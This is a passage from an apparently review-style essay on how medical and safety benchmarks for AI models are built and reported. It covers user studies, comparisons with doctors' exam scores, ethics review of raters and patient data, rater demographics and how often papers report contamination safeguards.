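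Information got lost in both directions. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out details the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant added symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants weren't good at picking out the right ones. Models could also be inconsistent. When two people described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, one was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

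Two tests without human participants did not predict these results. On 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, the models usually passed, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

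The study is limited because participants were paid £2.25 each to imagine an illness, and someone with real chest pain may describe it more carefully, or less. The main score also depended on naming a condition, but what matters most to a patient is going to the right place for care. The chatbots made no detectable difference to whether participants chose the right place, though even working alone they were right about this only 56.3% of the time, so there was little good advice to pass on.

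All three models are now several generations old. Newer models know more medicine, but that alone wouldn't help a user whose first message leaves out the important symptom, whereas asking better questions might. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) makes a similar point in response to the Oxford results, arguing that benchmarks usually start from a tidy case description and so skip the work of turning a patient's complaint into one. The format of the description also affects recent models' answers. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave six frontier models four emergencies in several formats. The share of answers that failed to send the patient to an emergency department ranged from 16.7% to 50.0%, depending on the format. The study had only four cases and no lay participants, but it would be unwise to assume that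 better models have solved the problem.

A more recent randomised study did involve the public. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 US adults through a Google health app. People who used one of two specialised AI agents to prepare for an appointment more often reported feeling ready for it than people in the control group, who had a chatbot with minimal instructions. The trial therefore compares two ways to build a chatbot and can't show that either is better than a search engine or a handwritten list of questions.

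People can also feel ready without having good information. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patients' questions. The physicians found clear differences in accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people rated all three favourably. The groups were small and the lay raters were mostly young Europeans, but the result is still a reason to measure what people decide as well as how satisfied they are. In the Google trial, independent clinicians did review the conversations, and they rated the specialised agents' as more comprehensive than the control chatbot's and about as safe.

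Researchers who study symptom checkers, the older apps that suggest a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, have struggled with the same problem for a decade. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* traces the usual method to a 2015 study in which a researcher, not a patient, typed 45 written cases into the apps. Most later studies used the same method. In *Symptom checkers*, Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) argue that written cases are not enough. They say researchers should recruit people in advance and have them record real symptoms as they arise at home. This would be slower than the Oxford design, but participants would not have to imagine being ill.

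### Why a pass mark is a poor substitute

A research group that can't afford to test doctors may compare its model with an exam's pass mark instead. A pass mark is the lowest score that an examining body will accept, so a model could clear it easily while scoring below nearly all successful candidates or doctors with ten years' experience. For questions from the US medical licensing exam, the pass mark is about 60%. If the invented 500-question benchmark used those questions, the model's 83% would be well above the pass mark, but that wouldn't show that it performed as well as a typical doctor. Candidates for a medical licence have also spent years on supervised work with patients, which the exam doesn't need to test again.

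Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 medical benchmarks to see how well exam results carry over to clinical practice. They classed 21 as tests of knowledge, mostly exam questions, 15 as tests of practice, such as conversations with patients or work in electronic health records, and three as a mixture. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on the knowledge tests and 45% to 69% on the practice tests. The review presents this as a gap of 39 to 45 percentage points and concludes that exam scores are misleading proxies for clinical readiness.

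The conclusion is reasonable, but the size of the gap is doubtful. The figures of 39 and 45 come from subtracting the lowest practice score from both ends of the knowledge range. With the highest practice score, the gap would be 15 to 21 points. The review's detailed results for individual exam-style tests are also lower than its headline figures, at roughly 61% to 79%. The scores come from different models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and o3-mini, all of which are now old. HealthBench scores are also a share of available points, while exam scores are a share of questions answered correctly. Gong and colleagues report low certainty in comparisons across benchmarks.

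Most of the practice tests also lack a human score in the comparison. One exception is DiagnosisArena, which consists of difficult cases from leading medical journals. The best model got 45.82% of them right, more than twice the average of about 20% for practising physicians. Without the physicians' score, the model's result would look like a failure, since it is the bottom of the practice range.

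Better evidence comes from holding more of the comparison fixed. Gong and colleagues cite work by Johri and colleagues in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% with written case descriptions to 62.7% when the model had to get the information through a conversation. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* keeps the tests the same and changes the model. Before medical training, the NAVER team's starting model scored 93% on US licensing questions but only 23% on HealthBench Hard. Training then raised the HealthBench Hard score in the model's reasoning mode by almost 28 points, while its scores on four multiple-choice medical tests moved by less than 0.3 points. Longer answers may account for some of that gain, for the reason given above. Even so, the exam results alone would not have shown that the model's conversations had changed.

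### Which doctors, and under what conditions

A result such as "doctors scored 75%" can describe very different groups of doctors. HealthBench, for example, doesn't label its conversations by specialty, as Flathers and colleagues point out, so readers can't easily check whether cardiologists answered the cardiology questions.

The clinicians' seniority can matter as much as the choice of model. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated psychiatric clinic, 14 medical trainees beat the strongest specialised medical model by an average of 27 percentage points on five objective measures, and eight experts beat it by 37 points. A developer could therefore make the model's shortfall look ten points smaller by recruiting trainees instead of experts. In LiveClin, chief physicians likewise outscored attending physicians. The experts in *MentalHospital*, however, received lower ratings than the best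 language models for expressed empathy and for the appropriateness of their treatment plans.

A fair time limit is harder to set. Gong and colleagues estimate that a physician needs five to ten minutes for each question in one set of detailed journal cases, so a 90-second limit would mostly measure the effect of rushing. HealthBench Professional allowed unlimited time, which is more than doctors have between appointments. If a hospital wants a system for ten-minute consultations, the useful baseline is what its doctors can do in ten minutes. For cases that a team would discuss for an hour, comparing the system with individuals working under a time limit would make it look better than it should.

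Doctors look up doses and guidelines at work, so a closed-book test understates what they can do, and it is particularly unfair if the model can search the web. HealthBench Professional avoided this by giving physicians web access. But ChatGPT for Clinicians, which scored 59.0, had a dedicated medical search tool, and The Decoder notes that it is unclear how much of its 11-point lead over plain GPT-5.4 comes from the clinical setup. To find out whether the product is worth having, a hospital could give it to half of its doctors and compare them, on the same cases, with the other half using their usual references.

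## When does an evaluation need ethics review, and whom does it protect?

A hospital that gives a chatbot to half of its doctors and compares them with the rest is doing research on its own staff. If managers saw individual scores, taking part could harm a doctor who did badly. Ethics committees exist to prevent this kind of harm. Whether a study needs their review depends on legal definitions that regulators wrote with medical and behavioural experiments in mind, and those definitions fit some AI evaluations poorly.

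### What a committee looks at

The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, sets criteria for approving research. Researchers must minimise the risks to participants, and the remaining risks must be reasonable given any benefit to participants and the importance of the knowledge gained. Physical danger is rare in AI evaluations, so a committee would mostly consider distress and loss of privacy. It would ask who will see the data and whether anyone could link it to a person.

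The committee also looks at consent. People should know what a task involves, including any upsetting material, before they agree to it, and they should be free to stop without penalty. On an online platform, people are hardly free to stop if they get no money when they quit halfway.

Ethics committees have traditionally worried that a large payment will tempt people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse, while critics of AI research mostly complain about low pay. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023) cites estimates that workers on Mechanical Turk earned about $3 an hour on average, far below the US federal minimum wage.

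Raters, baseline participants and people whose data is used in test items face different risks. Some raters read violent, sexual or abusive text for hours, and Hawkins and Mittelstadt cite research that found severe psychological effects on workers exposed to such material. People who take a test for a human baseline risk embarrassment, or trouble at work if an employer learns their scores. Patients and forum users whose scans or words become test items mainly risk a loss of privacy.

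### Who counts as a human subject

The main US regulation is the Common Rule, which many federal agencies share. It covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, and institutions can agree to follow it for their other work. A company that uses its own money to test its chatbot on volunteers may not be covered.

HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the US Department of Health and Human Services, defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher does at least one of two things:

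- obtains information by intervening or interacting with the person, and then uses, studies or analyses it
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information

Interaction includes any communication, so sending someone an online form counts. Private information includes anything a person gave for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay out of public view, such as a medical record. It is identifiable if the researcher knows whose it is or could readily find out.

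A rater meets most of the first condition, because the researchers communicate with the rater, obtain labels and use them. But the information must also be about the rater. If a radiologist labels a scan as showing pneumonia, the label is about the scan. The researchers may also hold information about the radiologist, such as bank details, but they don't study it.

Universities differ on what counts as human-subjects research. Kaushik and colleagues quote a Whittier College policy under which interviews about things or products, such as asking students about cafeteria menus, may not count. Loyola University's policy counts any project that gathers data through interviews, surveys, assessments or observations and publishes them, whether or not the data are about the participants. The same raters could therefore be human subjects at one university and not at the other. Few AI papers that use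 crowdworkers mention review, so readers seldom learn which interpretation applied.

### About the worker, or only from the worker?

Kaushik and colleagues defend the narrower interpretation. If a researcher labels 100 scans and hires a crowdworker to label another 100, both have done the same job, so either both are human subjects or neither is. Nobody would say the researcher was experimenting on themselves, so the crowdworker is better understood as extra help for the research team. The broader interpretation would also make nearly every scientist a human subject, since team members constantly give one another information that goes into their research.

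An evaluation is more likely to need ethics review when researchers study the workers who contribute to it. In one experiment that Kaushik and colleagues describe, some crowdworkers earned $0.15 for each question they wrote, while others also earned a $0.15 bonus for each question that fooled an AI model. The workers were human subjects because the researchers compared the two groups to learn how the bonus affected their behaviour. Researchers who compare raters' labels by age or gender are also studying the raters, so a benchmark that includes this analysis is more likely to need review.

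Others want a committee to review all such work. According to Kaushik and colleagues, a paper by Shmueli and colleagues suggests that all crowdwork for machine learning is human-subjects research. One argument for broad review is that the harm doesn't depend on what the researchers analyse. Someone who reads messages about suicide all day faces the same distress whether the study is about the messages or the reader.

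Kaushik and colleagues accept that workers can face such risks, but would leave their protection to employment law and workplace-safety rules. This is the weak point in their position because, as Hawkins and Mittelstadt point out, crowdworkers often have no employment contract and so lack those protections. Kaushik and colleagues have the better reading of the word "about", since the broad reading makes the word almost redundant. But if their reading prevails, a rater could have neither a committee nor an employer responsible for their welfare.

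The narrow interpretation also leaves a loophole. Suppose one team hires crowdworkers, studies only the models trained on their labels, and publishes the labels with an anonymous number for each worker. A second team downloads the file and studies the workers. Review may not be required for either project, although one team that did both would need it. Geva and colleagues did the second kind of study when they used published datasets to train models that predicted which worker had written a text.

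Kaushik and colleagues propose adding "releases" to the first condition's list of what researchers do with information. A team would then need approval before collecting data that others could use to study the workers. They also suggest that committees consider a group's related projects together, because a single team could split its own work in the same way.

### Exemption, and who may declare it

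The Common Rule exempts some studies with human subjects from most of its requirements because they pose so little risk. One exemption covers harmless behavioural tasks in which adults agree in advance to take part and give spoken or written answers. It applies if the researchers record the answers in a way that doesn't readily identify anyone, or if disclosing them would not expose participants to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation.

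HHS, which oversees the rule, doesn't require an IRB to certify an exemption, although Kaushik and colleagues insist on it. HHS's *Exempt Research Determination*, guidance that still uses the rule's pre-2018 section numbers, explains that the regulations don't specify who makes the decision or require a second person to be involved. HHS recommends that researchers not decide alone, because they have a conflict of interest. But it would accept a system in which a researcher completes a yes-or-no checklist, files it and starts work immediately, provided the checklist leads to correct decisions.

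Many institutions are stricter. The University of Nevada, Reno's *566. Exempt Review and Approval* forbids researchers to decide alone whether their study is exempt. Under the US National Institutes of Health's *Guideline for Investigator Responsibilities When Conducting Exempt Research* (2026), the agency's scientists receive a written determination from its review office before they begin. According to Ohio State's *Exempt Research*, a decision there typically takes about three weeks, and researchers who interact with participants still need their consent.

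"Exempt" in a benchmark paper could therefore mean that an independent reviewer examined the plan or that the researchers filled in a form themselves. Readers could judge the exemption much better if the paper also named the person or office responsible for the decision.

### Outside the United States

Ohio State warns its researchers that a US exemption does not apply in other countries. Those countries may still define a human subject in a similar way. Nanyang Technological University's *What Is a Human Subject*, from Singapore, uses almost the same wording as the Common Rule.

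SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by a committee that advises HHS, points out that the US approval criteria don't mention risks to people who are not research subjects. Canada's national research-ethics policy and the Declaration of Helsinki, an international code for medical research, do refer to duties towards such people and their communities. Under codes like these, a rater who is not a subject may still have a claim to protection.

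SACHRP wants US committees to consider non-subjects too, including members of the research team, when the risk to them is more than minimal. Many committees already do. This could help raters when a committee is already reviewing their study for another reason, such as its human baseline. But a study with no human subjects needn't go to a committee, so no committee would consider its raters.

European researchers must also follow data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives health information special protection and covers coded records if someone could link them back to a person. These duties apply whether or not a study counts as human-subjects research.

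### An expert, a test-taker and a patient

Suppose the group with the 500-question benchmark pays a cardiologist to write 50 questions. Kaushik and colleagues would consider the cardiologist part of the research team, so no review is needed, though the group still owes the cardiologist fair pay and a clear contract. If the group wanted to find out whether senior cardiologists write harder questions than junior ones, it would be studying the cardiologists and should consult an ethics committee before collecting the questions.

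Quality control is harder to classify. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) had seven trained reviewers rate chatbots' replies for signs of encouraging dependence. The team measured how often each reviewer agreed with three experts, before and after a training workshop, and dropped the reviewer who agreed least, at 69.5%. These figures describe the reviewers, but the team collected them to make the ratings reliable. Kaushik and colleagues would probably class this as refining a research tool, while a university with a broader policy might not. Either way, with only seven reviewers, colleagues might be able to guess who agreed least.

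A doctor who takes the 500-question test for a timed baseline is a human subject under either interpretation, because the score is about the doctor and the group uses it to draw conclusions about doctors in general. The study may well qualify for exemption, but only if the group handles the scores carefully, because a low one could damage a doctor's reputation. If there are only five doctors and the paper names their hospital, leaving out their names may not be enough to prevent readers from identifying them.

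A committee would also want to know whether participants hear in advance that exceeding the time limit will exclude them, as it did some people in HumanVQA, and whether they would still be paid.

Hospital records come under the second part of the definition, even if the researchers never meet the patients. In *An Automated, Contamination-Controlled VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) used private radiology reports from the University of California, San Francisco, to turn 2,509 cancer cases into 33,870 questions about medical scans. The university's IRB approved the study and waived the requirement to get the patients' informed consent.

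Unlike an exemption, a waiver still requires the committee to review the study. The committee must judge that the research poses no more than minimal risk, meaning the risk people ordinarily face in daily life or routine examinations. It must also find that the research could not practicably go ahead without identifiable information, according to the *Summary of Changes to the Common Rule* from COGR, an association of US research universities. Here, the researchers plausibly needed such information because they had to match each report to the right patient's scan.

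The patients had other protections in place of consent. Liu and colleagues kept patient data on the university's secure systems or on platforms approved under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and sent no clinical text through public consumer services. Outside researchers can't get the original notes but can request anonymised data under a formal agreement. This restriction makes the answers harder for outsiders to check, as with any hidden test set. Liu and colleagues also released their software so that other hospitals can build similar tests from their own records.

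The Common Rule covers only living people, and some patients in a cancer benchmark have probably died. HIPAA still protects their records for 50 years after death.

### Public posts about mental health

The hardest case involves people whose online posts about their problems later became test items. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) tested how five language models respond to people in a mental health crisis. Its 2,046 test messages came from a pool of about 239,000 in 12 public datasets, including counselling transcripts, support forum posts and artificial conversations.

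The researchers sought no ethics review because they recruited and contacted nobody and used only public text from which the datasets' providers had already removed identifying details. They argue that this is not human-subjects research under typical institutional policies. They still treated the messages as sensitive, did not try to identify anyone and reported their results in aggregate. The raters were all co-authors and could pause or stop at any time.

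The US definition supports their reasoning, although it doesn't govern researchers in Spain, the UK and the Czech Republic. The researchers didn't interact with the people who wrote the messages, so the first part of the definition doesn't apply, and neither does the second if nobody can readily identify those people. Getting consent from thousands of anonymous people would also be nearly impossible, and tracking them down would invade their privacy.

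The study also had a clear benefit. Its AI grader rated 17.5% of Grok 4 Fast's replies to messages about self-harm as harmful, compared with 1.2% of GPT-5 nano's. People in crisis already use chatbots, so somebody needs to find such differences.

The first reason for review is that people may not expect their posts to end up in an AI test. Someone who describes suicidal thoughts in a support forum, for example, may be hoping for sympathy from other members. Removing a username doesn't necessarily hide the writer, because a search engine may find the original post from a single sentence. Withdrawal is also difficult, because deleting a post doesn't delete the copies in other people's datasets.

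Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues relied on the providers to have removed identities properly. They also sent the messages to models run by outside companies, though this added little exposure if the text was already public.

The legal argument is sound if the messages are anonymous, but that may be true of some of the 12 datasets and not others. A committee could have checked, and might well have agreed that no full review was necessary. It could also have asked how the counselling transcripts became public, since people usually expect more confidentiality from a counsellor than from an open forum. The researchers' precautions were sensible, but an outside decision would have been more reassuring than their own appeal to typical policies.

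### What approval leaves unchecked

An ethics committee approved Liu and colleagues' benchmark, but their own results show that a model can score high on it without reading the scans. On one set of questions about lung scans, Claude Opus 4.6 got 56% right when it saw the scans and 73% when it saw a blank image instead. The answer key also relied on an automated check against the radiology reports, and no radiologist reviewed every item. A committee can object to a design so poor that it exposes people to risk without any benefit, but it doesn't certify that a benchmark's answers are right or that its scores mean what the authors claim.

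Under the US criteria, committees also aren't supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, including how others might misuse it. If a research group recruited biologists as a baseline for a test of dangerous knowledge, the committee would consider the risks to the biologists, but not whether the published questions could help someone make a weapon.

Harm to groups can escape review as well. Suppose a paper presents a benchmark built from anonymous posts, and the results suggest that members of a small religious community often misuse painkillers. The paper identifies nobody, yet people may think worse of the whole community. SACHRP acknowledges that research on non-identifiable data can cause such harm without coming under the regulations. It assigns responsibility to everyone involved, including funders, institutions, researchers and journal editors.

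Conferences and journals check for some of these problems. Hawkins and Mittelstadt describe the policies of two leading AI conferences as they stood in 2023. NeurIPS asked authors in 2020 for a statement on how their work might benefit or harm society, and replaced it with a checklist in 2021. ICLR adopted a code of ethics in 2021 that covers avoiding harm and respecting privacy, and its reviewers can flag possible violations. Under the code, authors should also assess and report whether they need ethics approval when people serve as annotators.

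These checks can catch a benchmark that might stigmatise a group or help someone do harm, risks that an ethics committee might never consider. But they usually happen after the raters have read the disturbing text and the researchers have copied the records. A company that publishes a benchmark only on its own website doesn't have to go through them.

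## Why report who the raters, participants and patients were?

Researchers who ask raters for their age, ethnicity or politics have more personal data to protect, and comparing labels across demographic groups may make the raters human subjects. Researchers need a good reason to take on these obligations, and the reason depends on what the people contributed to the benchmark.

| People | Characteristics likely to matter | What a reader can check |
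|---|---|---|
| Raters who set the right answers or grade replies | Profession, experience and country, and for questions about offence or harm perhaps age, gender, ethnicity or politics | Whose judgement the score measures agreement with |
| People who take the test for a human baseline | Specialty and seniority for clinicians; age, education and first language for lay people | Whether the comparison involves the kind of people the claim is about |
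| Patients or users who appear in the items | Age, sex, ethnicity, region and other illnesses | Whether the evidence covers the patients a reader cares about |

Readers can also use these details to check whether two groups are comparable. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand emotions, uses a first-person and a third-person group of annotators. Its appendix gives both groups' ages, countries and personality scores, which are broadly similar. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that a difference between the groups isn't due to one being much older or more anxious.

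### A disagreement that the label hides

Suppose 100 raters judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, and the majority view becomes the label. Eighty raters come from group A, where 30% call the reply harmful (24 people), and 20 come from group B, where 80% do (16 people). Overall, 40% call it harmful, so the label is "not harmful". With 50 raters from each group and the same rates, 55% would call it harmful (15 + 40 people), and the label would flip. The vote is tied when group B makes up 40% of the pool.

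Neither mix is automatically right. If a fifth of the chatbot's users belong to group B, 40% is a fair estimate of how many users would object. But the label hides that four in five group B users would object, and a model that often gave such replies would not be scored lower for it. If the reply is a joke about group B, there is also a case for giving that group's view extra weight.

A reader can see this disagreement only if the researchers report the ratings by group. From the pool's 80/20 split alone, a reader can infer only that group B had little influence. Real benchmarks tend to have far fewer raters per item, usually three to five per conversation according to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). If three raters were drawn at random from the invented pool for each reply, about half of all replies would get no rater from group B.

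### Studies that found differences

Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for a balance of ages and ethnic groups, to rate 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. After they dropped 19 raters for low-quality work, each conversation had 104 ratings. An in-house safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five more experts checked the label. The experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of conversations, mostly because the experts chose "unsafe" and the raters chose "safe". Changing who sets the labels could therefore change about a third of the answer key, but this comparison is between experts and the public, not between demographic groups.

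For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the replies. The models' ranking depended on whose ratings were counted. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, and Mistral 7B rose seven among participants in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. Participants also chose their own topics, so a model could drop in one country because people there asked about things it handled badly.

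Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. In the US data, when all 100 were white, the model they chose tended to suit the whole population better than the one chosen by a representative 100, but it suited non-white participants less well. As in the invented example, the average did not show that a minority was worse off.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) measured group differences more directly. Its 637 raters came from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. They rated 1,000 AI-generated images, shown with the prompts that produced them, on a five-point scale of harm. Adjusted for the image's topic and the raters' other characteristics, the probability that a woman would give a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. The probability was 0.57 for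 Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The age difference was statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

Grouping raters by a combination of characteristics revealed larger differences. Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with one another 1.39 times as much as they agreed with everyone else, while the ratio for Black raters of all ages was 1.12. The researchers had favoured images that earlier raters had disagreed about, which may have made the differences larger than on ordinary images.

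### Studies that found very little

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in the ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%. Raters with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings. Race, income and sexual orientation did not improve the predictions on their own.

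Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model to predict how a particular person would rate a text, using 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people on five tasks, including politeness, offensiveness and chatbot safety. Giving the model each rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions somewhat. Giving it an arbitrary ID number for each rater improved them much more, and adding the four characteristics to the ID made no real difference. For raters the model had not seen in training, the characteristics hardly helped. The earlier gain from the characteristics had come mainly from people with a unique combination of them, which identified each person just as an ID number would.

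Other evidence supports this. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variation between raters. According to *Beyond Consensus*, demographics don't consistently explain disagreement on tasks with little social content, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings.

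In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the PRISM participants came back two years later and compared four models without knowing which was which. A model tuned to each person's own past ratings did only marginally better than one trained on everybody's pooled ratings, which suggests that people's tastes in chatbot replies overlap a good deal. But the study didn't include a model trained on a narrow group of raters, so it can't show how much the pooled model benefited from the variety of its raters.

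These results are also evidence against using simulated people to fill gaps in a rater pool. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each participant, it reproduced the overall ranking of the models but predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own repeated answers did.

### How both can be right

Part of the conflict comes from counting ratings instead of people. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed 13,036 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were, in which an earlier analysis had found significant differences between groups of raters. In a reproduction of that analysis, Black raters scored comments 0.18 points higher than the reference group on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.04. Maurer and colleagues then gave every rater a personal baseline, because some people are harsher than others whatever their background. The difference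 stayed almost the same, at 0.19, but its standard error rose to 0.16, and no difference between groups was still significant.

The ratings came from only 262 people, about 50 each. The earlier analysis in effect treated 50 ratings from one harsh person as 50 separate pieces of evidence about that person's group. The same mistake makes a human baseline look too precise. In the new analysis, the plausible range for the difference between the groups runs from about −0.13 to +0.50 points. That range includes both zero and half a point, so the analysis doesn't show that the groups agree. Finding out whether they do would take more raters rather than more ratings from the same people.

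A characteristic can also explain very little of the variance in ratings and still change an item's label. Suppose a pool has equal numbers from two groups, and 43% of one group and 57% of the other call a reply harmful. Group membership explains only about 2% of the variance (0.14 squared), close to the figure in *PluriHarms*. Yet a majority of the first group would label the reply "not harmful", and a majority of the second would label it "harmful". If the figures were 5% and 19%, the gap would be just as wide, but both groups would label the reply "not harmful". The choice of raters therefore matters most for borderline items, and harm benchmarks often include many of these on purpose.

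Differences may also appear only on certain items and disappear when all items are averaged. In the Reddit data, Maurer and colleagues found no clear effect of any single rater characteristic, but hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters'. In a separate hate-speech dataset, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, and the reverse was true of liberals. Such findings call for caution, because an analysis that tests hundreds of combinations will find some effects by chance. When the researchers split the raters of a third dataset into two similar groups, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

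A rater's demographic group is a poor predictor of that person's ratings, but it is more useful for checking whether a label would stay the same with a different pool of raters. For that purpose, releasing each rater's ratings under an anonymous number is more useful than reporting the pool's average age, because readers can then measure the disagreement themselves.

### Patients: who is in the data and how well the model serves them

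On the invented 500-question benchmark, the model scored 87% on questions about patients under 65 and 67% on questions about older patients. These are subgroup scores, calculated separately for each kind of patient. A paper that reported only the make-up of the test, 400 questions about younger patients and 100 about older ones, would not reveal the gap.

A balanced dataset doesn't guarantee equal performance. A model could do much worse on women even in a test with 250 women and 250 men, and could do equally well on both sexes in a test with only 100 women. But a subgroup needs enough patients for its score to be reasonably precise. With 100 older patients, the 67% score has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. If 20 patients were over 85 and the model got 14 of them right, its true accuracy for that age group could plausibly be from 48% to 85%.

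Even a clear gap doesn't prove that the model treats a group unfairly. Older patients often have several illnesses, so the questions about them may be harder. If doctors' scores on the same questions also fell by 20 points, difficulty would be the likely explanation. If doctors did equally well on both groups, the manager should suspect a problem with the model. A clinician baseline is therefore more useful if it includes the doctors' scores for each patient group.

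The STANDING Together recommendations, a 2024 international consensus on health data for AI, advise dataset publishers to document who is in their data and who is missing. They separately advise dataset users to identify groups at risk of worse results and to test performance for those groups.

Researchers can also change a patient's details while keeping the medical problem the same. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) did this with simulated mental health patients who varied in race, gender and writing style. Small language models wrote about 29,000 answers to the patients' questions. The researchers removed answers that were too similar and had small models grade the rest, including one that had also written answers. Statistically significant differences between patients appeared only with particular pairs of answering and grading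 models. Agreement among the graders averaged 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On one set of answers, grades from two models led to opposite, statistically significant conclusions about which writing style drew more advice to see a doctor.

Larger models might agree with each other more. Still, when a study relies on one AI grader, finding a racial gap or finding none may be a quirk of that grader. Liu and colleagues recommend using several graders and publishing how much they agree.

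### Reasons to report less

A few characteristics can be enough to identify someone. In the politeness data that Orlikowski and colleagues used, only one of 506 raters was an Asian woman in her sixties with a college degree. Members of small expert panels, like the five doctors at a named hospital, are even easier to identify. Researchers can reduce the risk by publishing totals for each characteristic instead of a row for each person, although readers then can't tell whether, say, the senior raters were all men. PRISM's terms forbid users to identify participants, and its creators accept that some risk remains.

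Demographic categories also vary between studies and countries. Aroyo and colleagues put all Asian raters in one group, while Rastogi and colleagues separated South Asian from East Asian raters, so nobody can compare the two sets of results directly. PRISM participants described their ethnicity and religion in their own words because no fixed list suited every country. The researchers had to sort the answers into broader categories by hand before analysing them.

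Some characteristics are also irrelevant to the task. For a question about a drug dose, collecting a rater's religion would create a privacy risk with no benefit. The rater's profession and country matter because a pharmacist is more likely than a student to know the dose, and guidelines differ between countries. Choosing which characteristics to collect is harder for questions about harm or tone. In *PluriHarms*, experience of online abuse was among the strongest predictors while race was not, so the standard demographic questions may miss the characteristics that matter most.

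### Six raters in one table

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues*, describe their raters in more detail than "six experts". Their benchmark uses 608 Chinese messages about suicide, self-harm or despair. The raters scored 800 chatbot replies on five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reply showed empathy or asked about suicide risk. The team used these scores to check an AI grader.

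A table in the appendix gives each rater's role, years of experience, region and gender. Two are PhD-level researchers, two are licensed counsellors and two are data annotators with experience in mental health. Half are women, and four live in mainland China. These details let readers see that every rater had a relevant background, and object that only two were licensed counsellors.

The table can't show whether men and women judged the replies differently, because there are only three people of each gender and their professions also differ. Cai and colleagues suggest that the mix of regions and genders reduces the risk of systematic bias, but six people are weak support for that. The table also leaves out the people who wrote the messages. Since no two rows are alike, the raters' colleagues might recognise some of them, and simple totals would have given readers nearly as much information.

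The table also leaves out who did which job. According to the main text, six professionals independently scored the 800 replies. One part of the appendix describes three people each scoring all 800, while another describes 2,400 replies divided among three people, which would mean only one person scored each reply. Readers can't tell whether those three were counsellors or data annotators. A column listing each person's task would have been more useful than the one for gender.

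## How often do benchmark papers report each safeguard?

Cai and colleagues described their six raters more fully than many papers do. Several research groups have counted how often papers include such details, and others have counted how often papers mention contamination, human baselines or ethics review. Most of the rates are low, and they are hard to compare because each group chose its own papers and used its own definition of adequate reporting.

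### Contamination and hidden test sets

Chen and colleagues scored 56 medical benchmarks against 46 criteria. A language model read each benchmark's paper and documentation and proposed scores of 0 (not met), 1 (partly met) or 2 (fully met). Three language-technology researchers with experience in clinical informatics then corrected the scores and settled disagreements by discussion. They looked at websites and code as well as papers, so a benchmark could get credit for a safeguard that its paper left out. One criterion was that the makers had detected and handled the risk of contamination, and 49 of the 56 benchmarks (88%) did not address it.

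At most seven of the 56 benchmarks documented a hidden test set, assuming the scorers accepted one as a way to address contamination, which seems likely. The number could be lower, because makers could also address contamination with a canary string or by using only material newer than the models' training data. Some of the other 49 may have kept questions back without saying so, so we can't conclude that 88% had no hidden test set.

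Angulo and colleagues examined a wider range of documents. They collected 12 system cards (developers' reports on their own models), 20 benchmark papers and nine reports by outside evaluators, then excluded three of the 41, leaving 38. Because a system card can describe dozens of evaluations, the coders judged each document only on the first capability score in its main text. An author who had not coded any documents settled disagreements between the two outside coders.

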